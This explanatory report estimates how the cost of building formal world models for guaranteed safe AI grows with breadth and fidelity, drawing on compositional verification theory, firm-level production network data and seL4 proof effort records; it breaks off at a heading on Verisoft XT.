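# How the Cost of Formal World Models Grows with Breadth and Fidelity

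## What a formal world model is and what it costs to build

A formal world model is a mathematical description of the states an AI system's environment can be in and the rules by which the system's actions change them. Engineers write such models to prove safety claims in advance, for instance that a controller will never let a boiler burst, whereas testing can only show that the boiler has not burst so far. These models exist for narrow settings such as aircraft control, but some proposals for making advanced AI safe would extend them to far wider ones, up to supply chains and whole economies. Whether anyone could afford to build those depends on how fast the cost grows as a model covers more of the world and has to match it more closely.

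Guaranteed safe AI is the proposal that relies most on formal world models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, using the vocabulary of the world model. The verifier is a program that produces evidence that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. At best, this evidence is a proof that a simple checker can confirm. A valid proof doesn't ensure safety if the model is faulty, so the definition also requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

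### Levels of world model

Mathematically, the world model in this framework is a function. It takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and what state the world moves to. It need not describe everything. It needs enough detail to express the specification, and a model for keeping a drone off a runway can leave out the price of fuel. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining such a model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

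- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect (a "black box").
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, that is, models giving the chances of different outcomes and how an intervention would change them. People test the generator by checking that it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already written.
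- Level 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full, whether people or machines wrote them.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model again, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Level 5 gives the most safety because it rests on no assumption about the world that could turn out false, but few useful specifications can hold at that level. For example, no controller can keep a tank cool in every possible world, because in some of them the cooling pipe is missing. One system can mix levels, using strict models of its own machinery and looser models of the people around it.

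The levels also require different resources. A black-box simulator mostly takes data and computing power, an audited causal model takes experts' time, and a model verified against physics takes proofs, for which Dalrymple and colleagues expect "immense computational complexity". They think engineers can write adequate models by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable, citing work on aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. They doubt that a fully manual model can be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users, ecosystems or the world economy, and they turn to machine learning to generate models for those systems.

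A common objection is that the world is too complex or chaotic to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a model makes explicit. These replies give some reason to doubt that modeling is impossible, but they don't establish how much work it would take. Even if a dangerous AI relied on an accurate model, people might not be able to read it.

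Machine-learning researchers use the term "world model" more loosely, for any internal representation that lets a system predict what comes next. Such a model can predict very well yet be unfit for a safety proof. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but an engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, and which stated limits then no longer hold. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for an intermediate approach in which a system learns its model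 and builds alongside it a symbolic abstraction with a measurable error. Better and less expensive prediction therefore does not by itself make a formal model less expensive to build.

### Proofs that cover every listed case

Much of the hope for keeping formal models practical to build rests on leaving out detail without making the proofs wrong. A detailed model of the rinse tank in a bottling plant would track the heater, the flow of water and the air in the hall, and might predict a temperature of 41.3 degrees a minute from now. A much smaller model has only one rule, which allows any temperature below 50 degrees and assigns no probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, which means that the model includes everything that might happen and a proof must cover every case.

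Suppose the bottles deform at 60 degrees, and the specification is that no bottle ever meets water that hot. The proof is short and needs no model of the heater, because every temperature the small model allows is below 50 and therefore below 60. If the bottles instead deform at 45, the proof fails because the model allows 47 degrees, even if the real tank never gets above 42. As long as the bound of 50 is true, the small model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real tank can do and possibly more. A safe system may therefore be impossible to prove safe using this model, but a dangerous one will never be proved safe.

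The condition for soundness can be stated exactly. In a simplified form without probabilities, let F(x) be the set of states that can follow a detailed state x, let α(x) be the coarse label of x (here "below 50" or "50 and above"), and let G be the rule of the small model. The small model is sound if, for every x,

α(F(x)) ⊆ G(α(x)).

Whenever the detailed system takes one step, the label of its new state is always among the labels that the small model allows. For the tank, this means that the temperature never goes from below 50 to 50 or above. The small model saves most of the writing and some of the proving, but someone still has to show that this bound holds, using the design of the thermostat or measurements.

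Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend nondeterministic models for human behaviour. They doubt that a model of people could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence. A nondeterministic model instead lists the things each person might do, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. Researchers disagree about whether these lists can be kept short enough for the verifier to prove anything useful.

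### Six kinds of cost

The cost of a world model comes from authoring, data gathering, validation, audit, computation for proofs, and maintenance. These costs may grow at different rates.

Authoring a model means choosing its states and writing its rules. Dalrymple (2024) expects AI assistants to do much of this work under the supervision of experts in each field. That expectation appears in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder.

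The numbers in a formal world model have to come from data. The ARIA thesis lists spreadsheets, engineering drawings, images of charts and time series as sources, and treats repairing inconsistent data as a separate task. Better physics does not remove the need to gather data. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical law alone.

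Validation means checking the model against observations of the real system, rather than proving things inside the model. It continues after deployment, when a runtime monitor checks that observations still fit the model and switches to a safer fallback if they do not. The fallback needs its own design and proof because a self-driving car, for example, cannot just turn its controller off in traffic.

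Audit is the review of assumptions and specifications by human experts. Dalrymple holds that teams of people must audit any model that serves as the ground truth for a proof, and that people must therefore be able to read the modelling language. The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, adds that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand. Making proofs easier to produce would therefore not remove the work of auditing.

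Finding a proof and checking it both take computation, and finding it usually takes more. Ammann gives the example of a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path a system can take and so shows that the system settles down. A small program can check such a function even when it is very hard to find.

A world model needs maintenance because the world changes. An electricity network, for example, changes every time a household installs solar panels, and the first ARIA thesis considers keeping network models current as one application. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe AI spreads its costs over time, because new AI systems could be checked against existing specifications at a much lower marginal cost. For the world model, that saving lasts only while someone keeps it up to date.

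### Breadth, fidelity, time horizon and growth

Breadth is how much of the world the model covers. Its natural unit is the module, a separately written part such as one machine or one market. An interface is the set of variables through which two modules affect each other. For example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so an epidemic module and a power grid module need an interface if a single safety claim depends on both.

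Fidelity is how closely the model must match reality for the safety claim to hold. It depends on the specification as much as on the thing modelled. A model of the rinse tank needs very little fidelity if bottles deform at 60 degrees and a good deal more if they deform at 45, even though the tank is the same.

The time horizon is how far ahead the safety claim applies. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI system is safe over n steps according to the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plant controller that acts once a minute, guaranteeing 99 percent safety with this rule requires an ε of at most about 7 in a million over one day (1,440 steps), or about 2 in a hundred million over a year (525,600 steps). A longer horizon therefore requires more fidelity.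 One way to lower this requirement is to certify the system for a short period and then verify it again.

With fidelity and horizon held fixed, a single number can summarise how cost grows with breadth:

cost = a × Nᵍ

Here N is the number of modules, a is a constant, and g is the scaling exponent. If g is 1, growth is linear, so doubling the breadth doubles the cost. If g is above 1, growth is superlinear, so doubling the breadth more than doubles the cost, multiplying it by about 2.8 when g is 1.5 and by 4 when g is 2.

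Growth is compositional when widening a model requires work only on the new modules and their interfaces. If every new module instead forces a check of the whole model, building up to N modules takes 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 module checks, and g is close to 2. That is 210 checks for 20 modules and about 20 billion for 200,000. Ammann therefore wants a store of models and proofs in which adding a fact does not force a recheck of everything already there. Compositional growth can still be faster than linear, because a new module may bring more interfaces the larger the model already is.

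### A plant, a supply chain and an economy

In an invented example, a bottling plant has 20 modules, such as fillers, conveyors and the rinse tank. A supply chain has 100 such plants, or 2,000 modules, and an economy has 10,000 plant-sized units, or 200,000 modules. Each module in the plant takes one person-week of human work, and a person-year has 50 working weeks. None of these figures was measured, and real economies do not divide into plant-sized units.

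The plant model then takes 20 person-weeks to build. The table shows how many person-years the wider models would take from the same starting point, under four values of g.

| | Modules | g = 1 | g = 1.2 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling plant | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Supply chain | 2,000 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Economy | 200,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 | 400,000 | 40 million |

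If cost grows linearly with the number of modules, modelling the economy is a large but conceivable public project. With an exponent of 1.2, which would be hard to distinguish from 1 in a single factory, it costs about six times as much. With an exponent of 2, people could not feasibly build the model by hand. Misjudging the cost of one module by a factor of two would matter far less than misjudging the exponent by 0.2. Using one exponent all the way from 20 modules to 200,000 is also an assumption. Cost might rise slowly inside a plant, where one firm owns all the drawings, and steeply between firms that share nothing.

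### The measurement that is missing

ARIA's first thesis contains the outline of an experiment that could determine the exponent, at least for some domains. Dalrymple asked for application areas where the same problem occurs at five increasing sizes, n1 to n5, measured by the number of things the model has to cover. At n1 the problem is almost trivial. At n2 it is tricky but open to analysis, and at n3 it is of practical interest but routine for existing methods. At n4 it strains what seems practical today, and a solution at n5 would be a "game-changer". The candidate areas included electricity grids, supply chains and telecommunications networks.

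The list grades difficulty but doesn't require teams to report costs. A team that built models at all five sizes, to the same fidelity, and logged its hours and computing time would have five points on the cost curve. The exponent g between any two points is the logarithm of the cost ratio divided by the logarithm of the size ratio. If ten times as many entities took twenty times as many hours, g would be about 1.3.

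Such a curve would probably make the method look better than it is. The same thesis favored areas where scientists already agree on how things work, where measurements are easy to get, and where small differences in starting conditions do not greatly change the outcome. Those conditions help isolate the effect of size, but much of an economy does not meet them.

The second thesis, which followed the change of course that ARIA (2025) explained in an interview, no longer includes the list of sizes. Ammann uses "scale" to mean how close a verified product comes to real deployment, not the number of entities in a model. She writes that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size", but gives no figures. A brief follow-up search in October 2026 found no published cost curve for formal world models, so estimates of g have to start from the structure of the models and from hours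 recorded in neighbouring fields.

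## How connections between parts make cost grow

A model of a whole plant costs more than the sum of its modules, because someone also has to describe how the modules affect each other. If writing one module takes a person-weeks and describing one interface takes b, then writing a model with N modules and M interfaces costs

cost = a × N + b × M

The first term grows linearly with breadth. The second depends on M, the number of pairs of modules that are connected. M can be as low as N − 1, when the modules form a chain, or as high as N(N − 1)/2, when every module affects every other.

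Suppose that in the bottling plant a is 1 and b is 0.2, so that an interface takes one working day, and that the 20 modules have 40 interfaces between them. Writing the model then takes 20 + 8 = 28 person-weeks. Each interface has two ends, so a module has four neighbours on average. The interfaces connect 21 percent of the 190 possible pairs of modules. Both figures describe the same plant, but forecasts for a wider model differ greatly depending on which figure is assumed to stay constant.

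If each module has four neighbours, the supply chain model has 2,000 modules and 4,000 interfaces, and takes 2,800 person-weeks of work. The economy model, with 200,000 modules, takes 280,000 person-weeks, or 5,600 person-years. The work grows linearly with the number of modules, and interfaces only raise the work per module from 1 person-week to 1.4.

If 21 percent of all pairs stay connected instead, each module in the supply chain has about 420 neighbours and the model takes about 86,000 person-weeks. The economy takes about 842 million person-weeks, or 17 million person-years. The scaling exponent g is about 1.7 between the plant and the supply chain and 2.0 between the supply chain and the economy. A team that measured g on small models would underestimate it for larger ones, because interfaces make up a smaller share of the cost in small models.

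### Which case an economy resembles

The economist Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect something close to the four-neighbour case. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible. In a building, one of his examples, temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. An hour-ahead forecast for one room can therefore ignore the other rooms, and a week-ahead forecast needs little more than their average temperatures.

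A safety proof has to cover even weak interactions, so each one still counts as an interface. But the interface can be very simple, such as a bound on how much heat comes through the wall. Near-decomposability therefore lowers b more reliably than it lowers M.

Tax records give some idea of M. *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data* (Astuti and Piras, 2026) uses electronic invoices from 2019 to map sales between 1.64 million Italian firms. The map has 59 million links, each meaning that one firm sent another at least one invoice. That is 36 links per firm, and only about 22 of every million possible links. If 21 percent of pairs traded with each other, there would be about 173,000 links per firm.

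The number of links per firm also changes little between countries of very different size. Astuti and Piras compare Italy with Ecuador, which had 86,000 firms and 39 links per firm in 2015, and Hungary, which had 494,000 firms and 38 links per firm in 2021. Italy's network has 19 times as many firms as Ecuador's but slightly fewer links per firm, which fits the case where the number of neighbours stays fixed as the network grows.

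Other comparisons suggest that the number of links grows somewhat faster than the number of firms. Astuti and Piras compared the networks of firms within each Italian industry and found that links grew as N to the power 1.26, with a standard error of 0.07. Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2026), in *Firm-level production networks*, followed several national networks over time and found that links per firm grew as N to the power 0.33, so total links grew as N to the power 1.33. The 0.33 estimate rests on 35 yearly observations and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.42. The table applies each growth rule to the running example, starting from the plant's 40 interfaces.

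| How interfaces grow | Supply chain (person-weeks) | Economy (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours per module | 2,800 | 280,000 |
| N^1.26 (Astuti and Piras) | 4,600 | 1.1 million |
| N^1.33 (Bacilieri and colleagues) | 5,700 | 1.9 million |
| 21 percent of all pairs | 86,000 | 842 million |

At the scale of an economy, the costs in the two middle rows are four to seven times the cost in the first row and several hundred times lower than the cost in the last. These two rows correspond to a g of about 1.15 to 1.2 over the whole range.

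Firms are larger than the modules in the example, so another way to use the data is to treat each of the economy's 10,000 plants as a firm. The plants take 28 person-weeks each, or 280,000 in total. At 36 links per plant, there are 360,000 interfaces between plants, which add 72,000 person-weeks if each takes one day. But an interface between two firms may well take longer to describe than one between two machines in the same hall, because firms keep their data to themselves. At ten days each, the interfaces would take 720,000 person-weeks, more than twice the total for the plants.

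*Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) also finds sparse networks in six economies, including the United States and Japan. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the paper infers the links with a statistical model instead of observing them, and it attributes some of the shared pattern to that model.

An invoice is also only a rough proxy for an interface. A plant's purchase of office chairs is a link in the Italian data, but few safety claims would depend on it. Two firms that never trade can still affect each other by hiring from the same town or drawing water from the same river, and the model has to include these effects whenever the specification depends on them.

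### Why coarse models can be denser

Economists usually study whole economies with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. These studies typically divide the economy into a few dozen sectors (Pichler et al., 2023, *Building an alliance to map global supply networks*). At that level of detail, most sectors are connected. *Propagation of Economic Shocks in Input-Output Networks* (2014) finds that in most of the European countries it covers, the majority of sectors trade with a large share of the others.

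Merging firms into sectors produces this density almost automatically. Between two groups of 1,000 firms each, there are a million possible links from sellers in the first to buyers in the second. At Italy's average density, about 22 of those links would exist if they were distributed at random, and a single link is enough to connect the two groups in a table of sectors.

A coarse model can still take much less work to build, because it has so few parts. According to Bacilieri and colleagues, the most detailed American table has 405 industries. Even if all 81,810 pairs of industries had an interface, the formula gives about 17,000 person-weeks. However, each interface would summarise thousands of business relationships, so the one day the formula allows for it is unlikely to be enough. Replacing a group of modules with a smaller model also takes work, which a later section covers.

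Adding detail to a model can increase the number of connections per part. *Beyond Firms and Industries* (2024) compares a network of about 158,000 Japanese firms with a network of their establishments (factories, shops and offices). The average firm has 6.1 links and the average establishment has 10.0, because a single link between two firms can stand for several links between their establishments. The second figure is less certain because the researchers inferred the links between establishments. Even if splitting a sector into firms reduces the connections per part, splitting those firms into establishments may increase them again.

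### Hubs

Some modules connect to almost everything. If someone adds an electricity module to the economy model and connects it to all 200,000 others, the formula adds one day of work for each new interface. That comes to 40,000 extra person-weeks for writing the model, a manageable increase of about a seventh over the 280,000 in the four-neighbour case.

But the electricity module puts every pair of modules within two steps of each other. A bakery and a steelworks with no other connection both depend on the grid, so if the steelworks overloads it, the bakery's ovens stop. Real production networks also have hubs. Bacilieri and colleagues found that the firms with the most customers in Ecuador and Hungary sell to a very large part of the economy, while no firm buys from nearly as many suppliers. In Italy, Astuti and Piras found that a firm is on average fewer than four steps from the others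 it can reach through chains of sales, and that the shortest route usually runs through a hub.

Hubs also create maintenance work, and the amount depends on how often their promises change. If the grid operator changes the range of voltages it promises to supply, someone may have to recheck all 200,000 interfaces, which would take up to 40,000 person-weeks. Nobody has to recheck them if the operator rebuilds its power stations but keeps the promised range.

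### Every combination of states

Writing a model is only part of the work. A proof also has to cover how the modules behave together, and the number of joint states grows much faster than the number of interfaces. If each of the plant's 20 modules can be in 10 states, the plant can be in 10^20 combinations of states. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and adding one more module would make that ten times longer. Computer scientists call this state-space explosion. No value of g describes this growth, because the work increases exponentially and eventually overtakes every power of N.

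A program can often use the pattern of connections to avoid listing every combination. Suppose the 20 machines stand in a line and each affects only the next one. The program can then work along the line, one neighbouring pair at a time, to find out whether any compatible combination of states breaks a safety rule at one of the machines. That takes 19 × 100 = 1,900 checks instead of 10^20.

Treewidth measures how far this trick goes. Roughly, it is one less than the number of modules that a program has to consider together as it works through the network piece by piece. A line has treewidth 1, because two modules at a time are enough, and a ring has treewidth 2. With k states per module and treewidth w, the work grows roughly as

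N × k^(w + 1)

Adding a hub raises the treewidth by at most 1, because the program only has to track the hub's state along with everything it already tracks. If the hub has 10 states, the program does about ten times as much work.

Treewidth can be high even when each module has few neighbours. If N modules were connected at random with four neighbours each, the treewidth would typically grow in proportion to N, and the work would again grow exponentially. A model can therefore be easy to write but infeasible to check as a whole.

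Long time horizons cause the same problem even in a simple line. A proof that the line stays safe for a day has to follow each machine from minute to minute, so the program must treat each machine at each minute as a separate item. These items form a grid 20 wide and 1,440 long, with a treewidth of about 20, so the program needs roughly as much work as listing every combination.

Machines controlled by neural networks make this harder, because their states vary continuously, so nobody can list them. Ammann considers such systems too large and entangled for techniques designed for discrete, hand-written programs. Her programme is trying to address this with modelling languages that let people and machines reason about a system part by part.

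### The assume-guarantee rule

The main way to reason part by part is to give each module a contract, a guarantee about its behaviour that holds as long as stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) trace the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who formulated it in the 1980s, and give a general mathematical version.

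One module of the bottling plant is a heater that sends warm water to the rinse tank, and another is the tank itself. The specification requires the tank to stay below 50 degrees.

1. Look at the heater alone. Assume that the mains voltage stays within its limits. Prove that if the water in the heater is below 50 degrees now, it will still be below 50 a moment later. The heater then guarantees that the water it sends out is below 50.
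2. Look at the tank alone. Assume that the incoming water is below 50 degrees. Prove that if the tank is below 50 now, it will still be below 50 a moment later. This holds because mixing two amounts of water below 50 never gives water above 50.
3. Compare the two contracts. The heater's guarantee is the tank's assumption.
4. Conclude that if both modules start below 50 degrees and the voltage stays within its limits, the tank stays below 50.

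Capucci and Myers write the conditions for a single module as follows. Let φ(s) mean that the state s is safe, α(i) that the input i meets the assumption, and γ(o) that the output o meets the guarantee. If u(s, i) is the next state and v(s) is the output, the module satisfies its contract when

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

Connecting the modules adds two conditions. The guarantees of all the modules, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply each module's assumption. They must also imply the guarantee that the engineer wants for the whole system.

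Contracts greatly reduce the computation when they work. Suppose each module has 10 states and four neighbours, each of which can send it 10 values. Checking one module then means going through 10^5 combinations. The total number of checks grows linearly with the number of modules, so the plant takes 2 million checks and the economy takes 20 billion, which a computer could do in well under an hour at the speed assumed above.

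But someone has to find contracts that fit together. If the best anyone can prove about the heater is that its water stays below 65 degrees, the tank's assumption can't be established and the proof fails, even if the real heater never goes above 45. A contract that is too weak doesn't support the proofs of neighbouring parts, and one that is too strong may be impossible to prove. Much of b in the cost formula is the work of finding contracts between these extremes. The next section covers measurements of software projects, which indicate how much human work this takes in practice.

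#### When the assumptions run in a circle

Now suppose that a pump returns water from the tank to the heater. The heater's water stays below 50 degrees only if the returning water is below 50, so each module's guarantee now depends on the other's. If the two contracts don't mention time, they can't prove that the water stays below 50, because "if the tank is below 50, so is the heater" and "if the heater is below 50, so is the tank" are both true when both are at 70.

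The proof works again if it moves forward in time, one moment after another. Both modules start below 50 degrees. Each module's next temperature depends only on the current temperatures, so both are below 50 at the next moment and at every moment after that. Capucci and Myers's conditions have this form because a module's output depends only on its present state, so their rule allows feedback loops.

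This solution requires a delay somewhere in the loop. Economic models often assume that prices and quantities settle at the same moment, so there is no earlier moment to start from and the modeller needs a different argument. The solution also works only for claims that something bad never happens. Suppose one firm delivers once it receives parts from another, and the other delivers once it receives parts from the first. Both firms could wait forever without breaking their contracts, so the contracts don't prove that anything ever arrives.

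Loops are normal in an economy. Astuti and Piras found that 60 percent of Italian firms, nearly a million, belong to a single group in which a chain of sales leads from every firm to every other. Each of these firms indirectly supplies its own suppliers, so no order of checking them one at a time can prove every supplier's contract before its customers' contracts.

### Composing proofs of stability and probability

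The contracts for the heater and the tank are either true or false, but many safety claims are about amounts, such as how far a disturbance pushes a system from its normal state. Capucci and Myers extend the rule to these claims using Lyapunov functions, which are quantities that fall as a system settles.

For a module that receives disturbances from its neighbours, let φ measure how far the module is from equilibrium and let α(i) measure the size of the disturbance i. The module is stable in the required sense if

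rate of change of φ ≤ α(i) − (φ − λ(φ))

φ shrinks toward zero when there is no disturbance and stays small when the disturbance is small. The function λ, called the slack, describes how much of the module's tendency to settle down is lost by connecting it to others. The proof requires φ − λ(φ) to be zero at equilibrium and to keep growing without limit as φ grows.

Capucci and Myers show that when two stable systems are connected, their Lyapunov functions combine into one for the whole, and the slacks add up. Stability carries over only if there is "enough slack" left. For example, if each connection uses up a fifth of φ, the proof still works after four connections, with a fifth of φ remaining. A fifth connection uses up that remainder, and the proof fails even though each module is stable on its own.

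When a model has more connections, each one can use less of the slack, so its contract has to be tighter. Tighter contracts need more accurate modules, which take more work to build. Widening the model may then force people to redo old modules, in which case growth is no longer compositional. Capucci and Myers give the algebra and leave practical tools to future work, so it is unclear how soon this would happen in a real plant.

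Probabilities add a similar constraint. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained neural networks to steer a simulated agent through nine rooms while random noise pushed it around. The agent had to get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. When they tried to train and prove the whole route at once, they got no guarantee. They then split the route into trips between rooms and searched for a proof for each trip, with a limit of four hours.

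Each proof uses a function of the agent's position that starts at no more than 1, tends to fall at every step until the agent arrives, and is at least λ at the walls, where λ is a fixed number greater than 1. The agent can hit a wall only if the function climbs to λ, which happens with probability at most 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues prove a somewhat better bound. The guarantee for a whole route is the product of the guarantees for its trips. The best route had three trips with guarantees of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, so the guarantee for the whole route was about 33 percent.

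A 33 percent guarantee is better than none, but guarantees weaken as the number of trips grows, just as they do over a longer time horizon. A 99 percent guarantee over 20 trips requires a guarantee of about 99.95 percent for each trip.

The result also has conditions that a wide model may not meet. The state space must be closed and bounded, the rules of change must be known and continuous, and the trips must not form a loop. The trips are stages of one task in one small system, so the experiment is evidence about longer tasks more than about wider models. The guarantees can be multiplied here because each one holds from every starting point in the room where the previous trip ends. Before multiplying guarantees for modules that run side by side and disturb each other, someone would have to prove that each guarantee holds whatever the neighbouring modules do within their contracts.

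### Cascades

Some failures happen without any module breaking its contract. Suppose ten power lines share a load of 900 megawatts, and each line works as long as it carries at most 100. Normally each one carries 90. If one line fails, the other nine carry 100 each and keep working. If two fail, the other eight would have to carry 112.5 each, so they shut down, and the whole region loses power. None of those eight lines violated its contract, which only covered loads up to 100.

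Contracts that mention only a line and its own load cannot rule this out, because whether the load stays below 100 depends on how many of the ten lines are working. An engineer can add a variable that counts the working lines and write it into every contract, but each contract then depends on all ten lines. If the group's behaviour also depends on which lines failed and in what order, the shared variable has to record that too, which further increases the number of combinations.

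Giving up capacity can also keep the contracts local. If the ten lines never carry more than 500 megawatts in total, any five of them can fail and the other five will carry at most 100 each. The proof becomes simple, but the region loses 400 megawatts of useful capacity. For an existing grid or supply chain, the lost capacity may cost much more than the model.

Local contracts also don't account for common causes of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, then both fail with probability at most 1/n². With n = 1,000, this is one in a million. But if both components get their electricity from a grid that fails one time in 10,000, and neither has a battery, the probability that both fail is at least one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Each component can still meet its contract, because a contract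 that assumes a working grid doesn't cover grid failures.

A model of how shocks cascade through an economy also needs detail. According to Bacilieri et al., models that follow a shock from industry to industry generally give biased results, because firms in the same industry have different suppliers and customers, so a shock affects them unequally. Supporting a claim that a shortage will not spread may therefore require a model of individual firms, which has the most modules and interfaces to describe. Pichler et al. report that firm-level maps of supplier networks are typically unavailable to researchers and policymakers, even for single countries.

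## What verified software projects have measured

Programmers have proved claims about software for decades, and several projects recorded how much work it took. Verifying a program is much like building a formal world model, because in both cases people describe mathematically how something behaves and then prove that it stays within stated limits. These records are therefore the closest available evidence on how the work of describing and proving grows with size.

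### The seL4 microkernel

The project with the best records is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls how all other programs use the memory and the processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how the team verified seL4. They wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, a more detailed specification that a computer can execute, and the kernel itself in C. They used Isabelle, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step, to prove that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows. This is the same soundness condition as for the small model of the rinse tank.

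According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of C. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) puts the effort at around 20 person-years. About 11 of those were specific to seL4, according to Lin (2026), who reviewed the team's original paper. That leaves about nine person-years, or 45 percent, for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

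One-time effort like this can make growth look slower than it is. Suppose the tools take nine person-years for a kernel of any size, and the other 11 person-years of work grow in proportion to the kernel's size. Doubling the kernel would then raise the total from 20 person-years to 9 + 22 = 31. The scaling exponent g calculated from those two totals would be 0.63, although the work on the kernel itself grows with an exponent of 1.

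The seL4 team spent eleven person-years, or 550 person-weeks, on the proof, so it verified about 14 lines of C per person-week, or about 8 if work on the tools is included. At that rate, the one person-week per module in the bottling plant example might be enough for the rinse tank's single rule, but probably not for the control program of a real filling machine, which is far longer than 14 lines.

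The proof kept growing after the team finished the first version. Klein and colleagues report that by 2014 there were 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, while the code was still on the order of 10,000 lines. Much of the new material supported further claims about the same kernel, for example that programs can't get around its access controls. The effort a model takes therefore depends on both its breadth and the number of claims it has to support. But Klein and colleagues say the later security proofs took significantly less effort than the first proof, because the later ones could build on the abstract specification instead of the C code.

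The team also recorded how much work a change took. After they added reply capabilities, which let a program answer a request from another program, verifying the kernel again took around a person-year, according to the computer scientist Donaldson (2026). That is about 9 percent of the 11 person-years spent on the proof specific to seL4. The modified kernel was therefore much easier to verify than the original. A 1979 critique of formal verification, quoted by Donaldson, had held that there was no reason to expect this. But the proof did not grow compositionally, because the team had to make substantial updates to proofs they had already finished.

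### Proof size grows with the square of the statement

The ratio of proof to code differs a great deal between projects. CompCert, a verified compiler, has a little over five lines of proof for each line of compiler code, according to Donaldson, compared with about 27 for seL4. The ratio is useful for forecasting the cost of a larger project only if proof grows in proportion to code, and microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) argues that it does not.

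The evidence for this comes from Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, which are the smaller results that a large proof builds on, together with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from seL4 and from the two largest software verification projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs. In all of them, the size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved. The team's earlier work had found that effort is proportional to proof size, which gives

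effort ∝ proof size ∝ (statement size)²

A statement twice as large should therefore take about four times as much work to prove.

The number of words in a statement is a poor measure of its size, because a word can stand for a long definition. "The plant is safe" has only four words, but to understand it, a reader needs the definition of "safe", the definition of every machine it mentions, and so on. A useful measure of size has to count all of these definitions.

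The law is about single statements, so its effect on a wide model depends on how the engineers divide up their claims. Suppose that each module has s definitions, that there are N modules, and that c is a constant. If the engineers prove a separate statement about each module, the total size of the proofs is

c × N × s²

which grows linearly with N. If they need one statement that draws on every module, it has N × s definitions, and the size of its proof is

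c × (N × s)² = c × N² × s²

The second proof is N times as large as all the separate proofs together. The table shows both totals when s is 10 and c is 1.

| | Modules | One statement per module | One statement about all modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling plant | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Supply chain | 2,000 | 200,000 | 400 million |
| Economy | 200,000 | 20 million | 4 trillion |

In practice, a statement about one module also has to include the contracts of its neighbours. If each module has four neighbours and each neighbour adds one definition, a statement has 14 definitions and its proof size rises from 100 to 196. This roughly doubles the total at every breadth, so the total still grows linearly. But some claims can't be divided this way, such as the claim that the region served by the ten power lines keeps its electricity.

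microkerneldude draws a broader conclusion, that proofs can be expected to grow with the square of the specification. This is plausible for seL4, where the main theorem is about the whole kernel and, as Klein and colleagues point out, the parts of the kernel depend heavily on each other. Larger programs also tend to need larger specifications. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, compared the specification and the code behind each function that seL4 offers to other programs, and found that their sizes were strongly related.

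Still, Matichuk and colleagues compared large and small lemmas inside finished projects, not the same system built at several sizes, so their result doesn't establish that a kernel twice as large would take four times the work. That depends on whether engineers could keep the statements small as the kernel grew. Members of the seL4 team doubted this, writing that "interfaces are rarely small or stable", as Donaldson reports. They did divide the proof among several people, but only after designing special proof methods for each major step.

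### Shared state in Verisoft XT

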